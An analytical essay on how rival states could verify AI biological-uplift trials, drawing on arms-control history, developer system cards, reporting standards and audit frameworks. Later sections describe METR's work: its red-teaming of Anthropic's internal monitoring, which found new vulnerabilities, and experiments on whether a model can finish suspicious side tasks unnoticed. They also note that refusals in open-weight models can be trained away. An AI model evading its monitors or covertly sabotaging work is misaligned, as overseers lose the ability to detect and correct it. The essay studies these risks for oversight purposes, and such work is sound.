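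Iraq's dispute with weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War shows that a state can have an urgent reason for secrecy other than the one its rival suspects. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that concealed the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior US officials nevertheless took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that war would have been avoided if Iraq could have proved it had disarmed without endangering Saddam. That is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what US leaders would have done if inspectors had found nothing.

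Iraq had a record of successful concealment, so the officials had reason to be suspicious. But they made an error that Grossman's buyers could not make, because a seller with a full box of apples has no reason to leave it unlabeled.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the restricted activity is small, quick, hard to distinguish from civilian work, or carried out alongside other secrets. An uplift trial has most of these features. To judge one fully, B would want the threat model, the transcripts, the elicitation methods and perhaps the model itself. The threat model looks like weapons planning and could show which attacks A feared and was poorly prepared for. The transcripts could teach B's weapons scientists something new, and the elicitation methods could help B get more out of its own models. An inspector who copied these files would also leave with everything in them,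 whereas a visitor to a missile factory can't leave with a missile.

Even full access might not produce agreement. Fearon points out that analysts with identical information can reach different conclusions because the subject is complex. Two governments could read every page of a trial like Active Site's and still disagree about whether a modest gain on separate laboratory tasks was dangerous.

More limited access has worked before. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses historical cases to argue that states can reach arms control agreements even when relations are tense, if they balance transparency against secrecy. Coe and Vaynman's best example is the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. In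 the second round of talks, it proposed access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

US officials accepted that system even though they understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring never has to be perfect, because both sides gain from a deal and so have something to lose by cheating. Likewise, B would need a check strong enough to make stopping worthwhile and narrow enough for A to allow. It would not need to reach 0.89, the belief that would be justified if A were certain to be honest.

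## Can a secret trial be mistaken for weapons research?

A rival that hears about a secret uplift trial may doubt the trial's purpose as well as its result. State B might learn only that state A had recruited people, given them an AI model with its safeguards switched off, and set them virology tasks in a closed laboratory. A weapons program that needed to train staff quickly could look much the same.

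A positive finding makes the problem worse, because when A announces that its newest model gives people dangerous help with biology, it also reveals that it has such a model. If B believes the finding but distrusts the trial's purpose, it may decide that it needs its own model more than a halt.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. In Article I, its central provision, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, unless the type and quantity suit "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes" (quoted in Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2009). They make the same promise about weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use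 such agents in war or for other hostile ends.

Under the treaty, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, point out that the treaty sets no specific limits on the agents a state may use for permitted work. Judging compliance depends largely on judging intent, and they add that perceptions of an enemy inevitably influence that judgment. The ban on weapons and equipment doesn't repeat the exception for protective purposes, so lawyers have disagreed about whether a state may build part of a weapon to study it.

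A trial like Active Site's looks lawful by this standard, because its virus was harmless and Article I lists agents and weapons, not information about them. A secret trial with a dangerous pathogen would be harder to judge. A could say the trial was protective because it was meant to measure how much help A's model would give an attacker, but B would have little evidence besides A's word.

B could not send inspectors, because the treaty has no inspectors. Negotiators met 24 times between 1995 and 2001 to work on a protocol that would have created an inspection body. Under the draft, as Zanders and colleagues describe it, states would have declared their biodefense programs and certain laboratories and production plants. Inspectors would have made up to 120 random visits a year, with no more than seven in any one country, and could have investigated suspected violations.

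On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft and any further negotiation on it. US officials argued that inspectors would be unlikely to find secret weapons projects, which can be small, temporary and without distinguishing features, and that visits could expose companies' confidential information. They also argued, in a version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, that complete declarations would reveal too much about a country's biodefenses, but that exemptions would give a cheating state somewhere to hide its weapons work.

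The treaty's members rely on annual declarations rather than inspections. The declarations are only politically binding, and Zanders and colleagues judged that states had generally responded poorly. Dando and Whitby (2025), who had worked to strengthen the treaty almost 30 years earlier, hoped its members would resume that work but thought rapid progress unlikely.

### Legal risks for the people who run trials

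Researchers face the same uncertainty. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that anyone who studies AI assistance in weapons development, or publishes the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws, the BWC or the Chemical Weapons Convention. They consider this a particular risk for real-world uplift trials.

The BWC binds states, but national laws, such as a 1989 act in the United States, apply its ban to individuals. By 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Department of Homeland Security was telling its researchers and contractors that they might be breaking the law unless their work had gone through the department's treaty review. A company or nonprofit that runs an uplift trial may have no such review.

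Researchers often use proxy tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals or growing low-risk bacteria, to stay further from what the law prohibits. But proxies leave more doubt about how far the results apply to weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that governments often classify relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, which makes the size of the risk more uncertain.

A government with secure laboratories and its own lawyers is better placed than a nonprofit to test more realistic tasks. Its trial could measure the real danger better, but a rival would also have more reason to mistake it for weapons research.

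### The secret American projects disclosed in 2001

The United States has already faced suspicion over secret projects that imitated an attacker to measure a threat. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed three of them in the *New York Times* on September 4, 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the protocol.

The CIA began the first, Clear Vision, in 1997 to study how an enemy might deliver biological weapons. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed germ bombs. When its spies couldn't obtain one, it built a replica, and a contractor ran two sets of tests on how well the replica dispersed its contents. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts, and the testers used a harmless substitute for the germs.

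In Bacchus, a $1.6 million project, a Pentagon agency used commercially available materials to assemble a germ factory at a former nuclear test site in Nevada. The factory produced only harmless substitutes. The agency wanted to know how easily a state or terrorist group could build such a plant, and whether the purchases would reveal it. An uplift trial similarly tests what an attacker could do with the tools on the market.

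Project Jefferson, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, covered a range of work on biological threats. In 2001 the agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal, so that it could test the vaccine given to American soldiers. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. *U.S. Approves Development of Enhanced Anthrax* (Arms Control Today, 2001) reports that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the work in mid-October, after consultations found "no legal roadblocks." The US government had not made the strain when the article appeared.

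U.S. government lawyers concluded that Clear Vision was lawful because its intent was defensive, and they approved Bacchus for the same reason and because nobody intended to produce a real weapons agent. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held on the day of the disclosures, spokesperson Victoria Clarke stressed that the work had gone through legal reviews, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. Asked about the secrecy, Clarke replied that it was better for hostile countries to know as little as possible. Clarke also said that the treaty allows small quantities of a known agent for defensive study, but Article I contains no such limit and requires only that the quantity have a peaceful justification.

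Experts disagreed about whether the projects were legal. A State Department official had argued inside the government that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation" (Brugger, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, 2001). Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior Russian official, said countries could develop vaccines but would violate the ban by developing a new strain of anthrax (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research*, 2001). James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal."

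The secrecy itself also did damage. The United States had declared its biodefense work in more detail than many other countries, but it had never declared Clear Vision, Bacchus or the Nevada site. Zanders and colleagues attribute the international concern more to doubts about why the United States hid the projects than to the projects themselves. Clarke denied that a wish for secrecy had influenced the rejection of the inspection protocol. But administration officials had told the *Times* that it was a significant reason, and one of Clarke's own objections to the protocol was that it would expose US biodefense capabilities.

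The White House did not know the full extent of the work either. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not told it about the germ factory, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programs. A leader could therefore sincerely reassure a rival about secret research and still be wrong.

The immediate reaction abroad was mild. One European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off suspicious work as biodefense, and that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done the same. The September 11 attacks came a week after the story, so the response is weak evidence of how rivals would behave without such a crisis. When the United States accused Iran of having a biological weapons program that November, Iran cited the secret American projects in its reply. Leonard told Brugger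 that arguable violations seldom become big issues unless some government takes them up for unrelated reasons, which states competing over AI could easily have.

### Could AI rivalry change how China judges American intent?

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (September 24, 2026) that a secret trial could be mistaken for weapons research. A meeting held that day launched a US-China dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

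Paxton starts from the difficulty of identifying intent. Biologists use the same tools for medicine and for weapons, so watching someone use them reveals almost nothing about their aims. A state's interest in biological weapons also depends on its wider goals and can change with them. An observer who can't see intent directly will therefore look for clues in the rest of its relationship with that state.

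Paxton then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their perceptions and how they interpret ambiguous signals than on objective facts. In Paxton's summary, Jervis showed that leaders generally assume the worst about one another, and that suspicion in one area of a rivalry spreads to others. Prominent Americans want to keep the country's lead in AI and shut China out of the gains, while leading figures put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 25%. China may see its exclusion from such a technology as a threat, despite any reassurances. It might then also reconsider whether the United States wants a biological weapon, particularly if it saw no adequate safeguards on American AI.

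The argument is plausible, but Paxton presents it as a possibility and gives no example of a government misreading an uplift trial. He also acknowledges that China might not expect a country with a lead in AI to want biological weapons, because they are unpredictable and slow compared with other weapons.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that suspicion spreads from one technology to another. Meselson's 2001 book review, *Bioterror*, recounts the memoir of Ken Alibek, who ran a Soviet anthrax weapons plant in the 1980s before defecting. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile, but Alibek wrongly believed the renunciation was a hoax and cited the American arms buildup as a reason to expect an attack. He inferred a biological threat largely from other kinds of weapons, much as Paxton fears China might infer one from AI.

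This is one man's account, and a person who made illegal weapons had an interest in believing that the other side did too. His account is better evidence that officials can make this mistake than that it drove Soviet policy. Gorbovsky's reaction in 2001 is closer to how a state might react to a trial, since he was judging a specific American experiment. But he was responding to a plan to create a new strain of a lethal germ, which is far more alarming than novices practicing on a harmless virus.

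It is therefore reasonable to plan for B mistrusting a trial's purpose, though these cases don't establish how likely that is. The risk is probably greatest for a classified government trial that uses dangerous pathogens and is revealed by a leak.

### What a state could reveal about a trial's purpose

A's easiest precaution would be to declare that a trial exists before B hears of it from someone else. A could name the sponsor, the dates and the general question without helping an attacker. Clarke conceded in 2001 that the press had not revealed enough detail to harm the program, which suggests that the government could have disclosed at least that much itself. Leonard argued for doing such research openly, because other countries interpret a secret program as harshly as possible once someone exposes it.

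*Structuring Biodefense* (Okutani 2007), a history of the US program, argues that American medical defenses improved after 1969, when the work was largely unclassified, and that the secrecy imposed after 2001 would increase the risk to the country. This argument applies only partly to uplift trials, because researchers can publish a vaccine study more safely than a transcript that coaches a novice.

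A declaration also can't prove that its list of trials is complete. The American declarations were detailed and still left out the projects that caused the trouble. But A would lose credibility if B later found a trial missing from the list, so a list reassures B somewhat more than silence would.

Using only harmless proxy tasks would help more, because it would remove much of what a rival might object to. Zanders and colleagues list widely accepted signs of an offensive program, including new disease strains, delivery systems and facilities for producing agents. The 2001 projects involved or planned versions of all three, while the Active Site trial involved none. Still, Clear Vision remained in dispute even though its materials were harmless, because its critics objected to the bomb itself rather than its contents. A trial that joined harmless tasks into a rehearsal of a complete attack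 could provoke a similar objection. If the trial was secret, B also could not confirm that the participants had worked only on proxies.

Publishing the ethics approval would reassure B least about the trial's purpose, because an ethics committee mainly checks that a study protects its participants and doesn't rule on whether it complies with the BWC. A treaty review would address B's concern more directly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes how five countries checked their own biodefense work in 2008. In Canada, three nongovernmental experts with security clearances received briefings on every project, including classified ones, and published a yearly report on the unclassified part. The US Department of Homeland Security reviewed about 150 projects a year and considered how each might look to outsiders. The German military did no classified biodefense research, and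 foreign nationals sat on the council that reviewed its proposals.

Participants at the meeting where officials presented these systems doubted that a review alone would convince other countries. Outsiders would also ask whether the review covered all the relevant work, whether the country respected the rule of law, and whether officials followed the process in practice. The American government cited its legal reviews in 2001, and Gorbovsky objected to the anthrax plan the next day. A could answer some of these questions by publishing the review's scope, membership and conclusions, and by including foreign scientists, as the German military did. B would then have some evidence of the trial's purpose without seeing the transcripts.

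## How much can a published summary prove?

The easiest way for State A to support a trial result is summary disclosure, which means publishing the trial's question, design and main results while withholding the hazardous detail. This requires no treaty or inspectors, and AI developers already publish such summaries in the reports (often called system cards) that they release with new models. These reports vary widely in content, so researchers and governments have begun to set out what a good one should include.

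### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat model, test construction and grading, elicitation, scores, comparison with people, and interpretation. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. McCaslin and colleagues believe a report that falls short on any criterion gives too little detail for independent scrutiny.

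The criteria on interpretation bear most directly on a rival's doubts. Developers should state what result would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. They should describe any notable disagreement among their staff. In one invented example, a company tells the British and American AI institutes beforehand that it will raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is a novice uplift of 30 percentage points or more. The figure is only illustrative, but a conditional halt would need the same kind of statement.

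Developers can omit hazardous detail without losing marks if they give it to an independent third party, such as a national AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. They can also black out parts of a sample question. The standard's example leaves out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but gives the length of the missing steps (about 600 words) and the question's difficulty (54th percentile). This gives readers some idea of how hard the test was.

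The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, not trials with human participants. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Testers should disclose:

- how they chose the task and the measurements, and whether experts advised them;
- what they meant by "novice," how they recruited participants, and how much biology and AI experience those people had;
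- what effects the sample was large enough to detect;
- how they kept the comparison group away from AI, and any notable breaches;
- which models participants used, with what training, tools and safeguards.

Hong and colleagues published nearly all of this for the Active Site trial, so the list is realistic for a trial on harmless material.

STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported. A badly flawed test can meet every criterion if the report gives readers enough detail to find the flaws. This suits a rival, who wants evidence rather than the developer's verdict, but it depends on the report being true.

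### Canada's guidance on hazardous data

In 2026 ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, published the institute's advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The advice makes transparency the default. At a minimum, evaluators should explain a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous datasets, findings about how to defeat a model's safeguards, and questions that developers could train on. Like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the guidance lets trusted governments see more than the public.

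ISED suggests that, instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, evaluators describe how they created and validated it, and provide metadata and perhaps some made-up examples. State A could do the same for a secret rubric, reporting, for example, that two virologists wrote it, two others checked it independently, and the team dropped five items on which they disagreed. This would tell B that A had a procedure for catching errors, without giving an attacker anything useful. But B would have to take A's word that the four virologists existed and knew their subject.

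ISED also wants nearly every evaluation to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 may not be better. Developers' uplift trials often have far fewer than 100 participants.

### What developers have published

Anthropic reports that it has run several controlled trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, the trial behind the company's May 2025 model report gave groups of eight to 10 contractors up to two days to draft a complete plan. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concludes from this and other tests that the company could not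 rule out the degree of uplift for which its policy required stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards in place.

The trial had a comparison group and outside graders, although the company was presumably paying them. Its weakness was its small size. If graders passed or failed each plan, seven passes in one group of 10 and two in the other would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Scores on a detailed rubric can reveal smaller differences, but a few unusually able recruits could still decide the result.

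Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists uplift trials among its methods, but the human results it presents are mostly ratings by experts who worked with the model, with no comparison group. The experts scored uplift from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Anthropic printed the full scale, which shows that a developer can safely publish at least a general rubric.

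The third study in the table comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November.

| | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Develop attack scenarios with the model | Plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus |
| Participants | 8–10 per group | Small expert panels | 10 per group |
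| Comparison | Internet only | None | Another AI model |
| Grading | Deloitte, with a detailed rubric | Experts' own ratings | One expert, with 14 indicators |
| Safeguards | Removed | Mostly removed | Not stated |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" in biological and chemical risk. SecureBio, an outside tester, provides some support in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which describes meaningful uplift for experts on dual-use tasks, though people still had to supply judgment. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or four other companies.

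### Reading the Beam study as a rival's analyst

Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. Reflection AI tested whether it would help a novice more than Kimi K3, another open-weight model, from China. Twenty people with no scientific education beyond school had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus, using only the model assigned to them. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

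A skeptical analyst in another country could start by checking the arithmetic. Eight of the 10 Kimi users and nine of the 10 Beam users scored zero. Reflection AI reports that one Kimi user scored 56, which is 85% of that group's 66 points. The figures are consistent, and they show that the gap between the averages comes almost entirely from one person.

The analyst can also use the counts to calculate an interval for the true rate, which runs from 0.3% to 45% for one nonzero score in 10. Only three people in the study had nonzero scores. If the two models were equally helpful, at most one of those three would have been in the Beam group about half the time. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant.

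The company excluded one further participant, who did not finish, and did not say which model that person had used. This omission matters more here than it would in most studies, because a single Beam user with a score of 56 would have raised the group's average from 0.4 to about 5.5, close to Kimi's.

A bigger problem is that the trial's results seem inconsistent with other results. On a written test about handling human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 models, while a score of 31% would have beaten the median expert. Yet in the trial, nine of the 10 novices who used it earned no points. By contrast, UK AISI's study of virus-recovery plans found a large gain for novices. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, also reports a large effect in a virology uplift trial, where average scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for people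 using that model as an agent.

Refusals could explain part of the conflict. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection AI doesn't say in its account of the trial whether the testers had switched off Beam's refusals. If they hadn't, the low scores may reflect refusals, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train away.

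The company's conclusion also fails because no group worked without AI, so the trial had no baseline from which to measure uplift. The study could at most show that Beam helps less than Kimi K3. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with each other can have a ratcheting effect, in which each new model looks acceptable beside the last while the absolute danger grows. A halt triggered by an absolute level of danger could not be based on such comparisons.

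The analyst can therefore reject the negative finding using only the published summary. Reflection AI deserves credit for this because it published the individual scores and a frank list of limitations. The finding would have been harder to refute if the company had reported only "no material uplift".

### What a summary leaves uncheckable

Readers can check a good summary's sample size, intervals, exclusions and consistency, at least for errors and contradictions. Task difficulty is much harder to judge. Seventeen of the 20 people given the Beam task scored zero, which suggests that the task was too hard, or the pass marks too strict, to detect moderate help. Without seeing the plans, an outsider can't tell whether those 17 people wrote nonsense or narrowly missed every mark. Several of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed also found written planning tasks "highly dubious" as a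 stand-in for realistic threats, a criticism that applies to Anthropic's 2025 trial too.

Outsiders can only partly assess elicitation. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September report, examined an automated test in which the model designed RNA sequences. Anthropic had disclosed the time limits and the model's computing budget, so the reviewers could estimate that people who took the test had two to 10 times the model's resources. But they could not find out how much better the model would have done with more. They agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, but objected that fewer than 10 experts may have taken part in the human tests and that no third party had verified the biological and chemical findings.

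The fairness of a rubric is even harder to establish. The experts who wrote Beam's rubric left out several key indicators so that the document would not itself be hazardous. This is more damaging than withholding a rubric from readers, because it changed the measurement. A plan could get no credit for the omitted parts it got right, or score high while getting them wrong. The testers could have graded with a complete rubric in a secure room and then published a description of it, as ISED suggests for datasets. The client could also adjust the rubric's weights, and Reflection AI doesn't state when it settled them. The choice of weights hardly matters here, since none could raise the score of a plan that met none of the indicators.

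A published summary doesn't reveal unreported trials. "None" in the Future of Life Institute's table could mean that Google ran no uplift trial or that it ran one and didn't report it. The set of published trials also changes over time. Anthropic listed a virology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5 and also listed one in "creative biology" for Opus 4.6. Tests can change for ordinary reasons as models improve, and the September report explains that the company may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier. But a rival can't tell whether the trials changed for those reasons or because the company preferred convenient results. If a state ran five trials of a useless model, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would show an effect at the 5% level, and the state could truthfully publish only that one.

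Updating a test can change which of two models scores higher. Anthropic updated its version of a standard virology test in 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and it disclosed both sets of scores. If it had published only one set, readers could have concluded that either model was more capable, depending on which set it chose.

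### Summaries of positive and negative findings

If the numbers are genuine, a summary supports a positive finding better than a negative one. One sound trial is enough to show that a model can help novices. Poor elicitation and unskilled participants usually make uplift look smaller, so they give B little reason to doubt a large effect that A reports. B may still ask whether the comparison group had a fair chance, whether the task has much to do with a weapon, and whether A invented or selected the result. A good summary answers the first question well and the second partly.

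To believe a negative finding, B has to accept that the testers tried hard enough, chose a task of suitable difficulty and recruited enough people. A failure in any of these could hide a real danger. A summary can therefore discredit a negative finding much more easily than it can establish one, as the Beam study shows. A state that wanted a negative result could probably get one from a single small trial, without lying or concealing other trials, since even the much larger Active Site trial was likely to miss a moderate effect.

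The positive ratings in current reports are weak evidence of uplift, because developers often adopt them as a precaution. OpenAI rated GPT-5 "High" as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, preserves OpenAI's explanation. Anthropic likewise treats its recent models "conservatively" as able to help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. It adds that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place.

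Before halting its own training, B would want to know whether A had found danger or had only failed to rule it out. An agreement could require A to state which in the summary, along with the estimated effect and its uncertainty interval.

The two states would also need a number to compare the effect with. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common danger thresholds for AI companies but found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical one. They also note that companies' reliance on internal tests makes it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed any threshold. Verbal judgments are even harder to compare. In June 2026 Anthropic called the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 "limited" for people who otherwise lacked the ability to make biological weapons. That month it also judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards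 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced groups, and said that its verdict on novel weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. By September its verdict on the similar Mythos 5.1 carried only "some uncertainty." B could see that the wording had changed but not how much of the change came from new evidence.

### Does detail make a false report expensive?

The best argument for relying on summaries is that a detailed one is risky to fake. A state risks little by falsely announcing a danger without details, but a summary with group sizes, scores, dates, exclusions and named graders contains dozens of claims that later evidence could contradict. Participants may talk, a grading firm may object, and other laboratories may test the same model and find nothing. The state must also keep its future reports consistent with the invented one. An honest state can therefore distinguish itself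 by giving more detail than a dishonest one would risk.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders do check. The reviewers of Anthropic's September report compared the people's resources with the model's line by line, and ConductAtlas records when companies change individual sentences in their safety documents. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated public log of changes to its report on GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez and colleagues used the original records to correct part of the accepted explanation of the Active Site trial within a year.

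Even a fairly weak deterrent would matter. In the earlier calculation, where B thought A equally likely to be honest or strategic, B put the probability of danger at 0.44 after an unsupported announcement of danger. If fear of exposure stopped just over a fifth of the strategic state's false announcements, B would think danger more likely than not. If it stopped half of them, the probability would rise to 585 ÷ (585 + 35 + 350) = 0.60.

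But exposure may come too late to protect B. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured data on the risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and tobacco companies, which defended their products with flawed research for decades. A state that gained a year's lead from a false alarm might accept embarrassment five years later. A government could also run its trial with cleared staff who would face prison for talking. A company that hires contractors and an outside grading firm has many potential witnesses, so a detailed summary from a company is more credible than a government's summary of the same length about a classified trial.

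The argument is also weaker against selective publication than against fabrication. A state that publishes only its most convenient real trial has nothing to fear from that trial's participants or graders, because every number is true. It would risk exposure only if it had already told B which trials it planned, what result would count as dangerous and when it would report. McCaslin and colleagues' criterion on registering interpretations in advance covers part of this, and a cryptographic commitment could fix the rest of the plan without revealing it. If B had a list of the planned trials, it could at least ask about any that were never reported.

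## Can an independent reviewer vouch for the withheld files?

A reviewer who reads the withheld files can check much that a published summary leaves open, such as whether the graders were fair, whether the task was too hard, and whether the model's answers helped anyone. A rival state then has to trust the reviewer instead of the state that ran the trial. How much that helps depends on what the reviewer could see and whether the review could catch deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes.

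### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can justify. The paper also gives cost estimates but describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Methods | Estimated cost | Can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Questions to the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests; interviews with key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out |
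| 2: Moderate | Partial view of the system's workings; samples of test logs; unredacted safety arguments | Repeating some of the company's tests; interviews across departments | $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results |
| 3: High | All models, training data and relevant staff | Continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
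| 4: Very high | The same, plus hardware and physical sites | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

The lower two levels assume that nobody is lying. At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value and can miss abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That is reasonable for a customer choosing a supplier, but State B can't assume it about State A, because possible deception is the reason B wants a review.

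Level 3 drops most of these assumptions, but it still requires monitoring equipment that works as intended and at least one honest, competent auditor. Brundage and colleagues concede that when the stakes are very high, a party who believes the company would exploit any opportunity to cheat would not rely on level 3. A rival state deciding whether to halt its AI training nearly fits that description.

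Only level 4 is meant to give "treaty-grade" confirmation, and the paper suggests it may eventually be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety standards. According to the paper, level 3 was very difficult and level 4 infeasible in January 2026, but level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

The pilots since then look more like the lower levels. METR ran one with several AI companies in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which some companies had to approve METR's evaluation reports. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymize that information. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing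 material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from another organization. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which suggests that level 3's reliance on working monitors is a real weakness.

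Reviewing one trial is a much smaller job than auditing a whole company, so states could borrow some of the stricter methods, such as using several independently chosen teams, without waiting for all of level 4. But a narrow review is prone to what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which auditors reach a correct conclusion about one system but miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Reviewers could confirm A's negative finding without learning that A had a stronger model in another building.

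### What METR found behind Anthropic's redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the most detailed public examples of outsiders reading unredacted AI risk material. The reports cover the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe, not biological weapons, but the reviews show how a reviewer can comment on secrets without revealing them.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages cut from the public version, and a draft of its internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR then assessed the cuts by their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and their relevance to METR's disagreements with the report.

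Anthropic had attributed four cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released some information from one of them. The hidden text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR therefore knows that the five cuts don't hide a damaging result, which the public version alone could not have established.

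METR learned more from private correspondence with Anthropic than from the redacted text. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report. An assessment of redactions covers only what someone wrote and then removed, so a state could easily pass it by leaving awkward facts out of the report from the start.

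METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. It criticized the evidence, particularly the company's reliance on a small survey of its own employees to judge the limits of the model's autonomous abilities. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a secret trial on an unreleased model would have no such record.

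These reviews also changed what the public could read. During the 2025 pilot, an earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR also persuaded Anthropic to describe, in general terms, some redacted evidence about how its models differed. METR has also disagreed with a main conclusion. METR (2026) found in May that one section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

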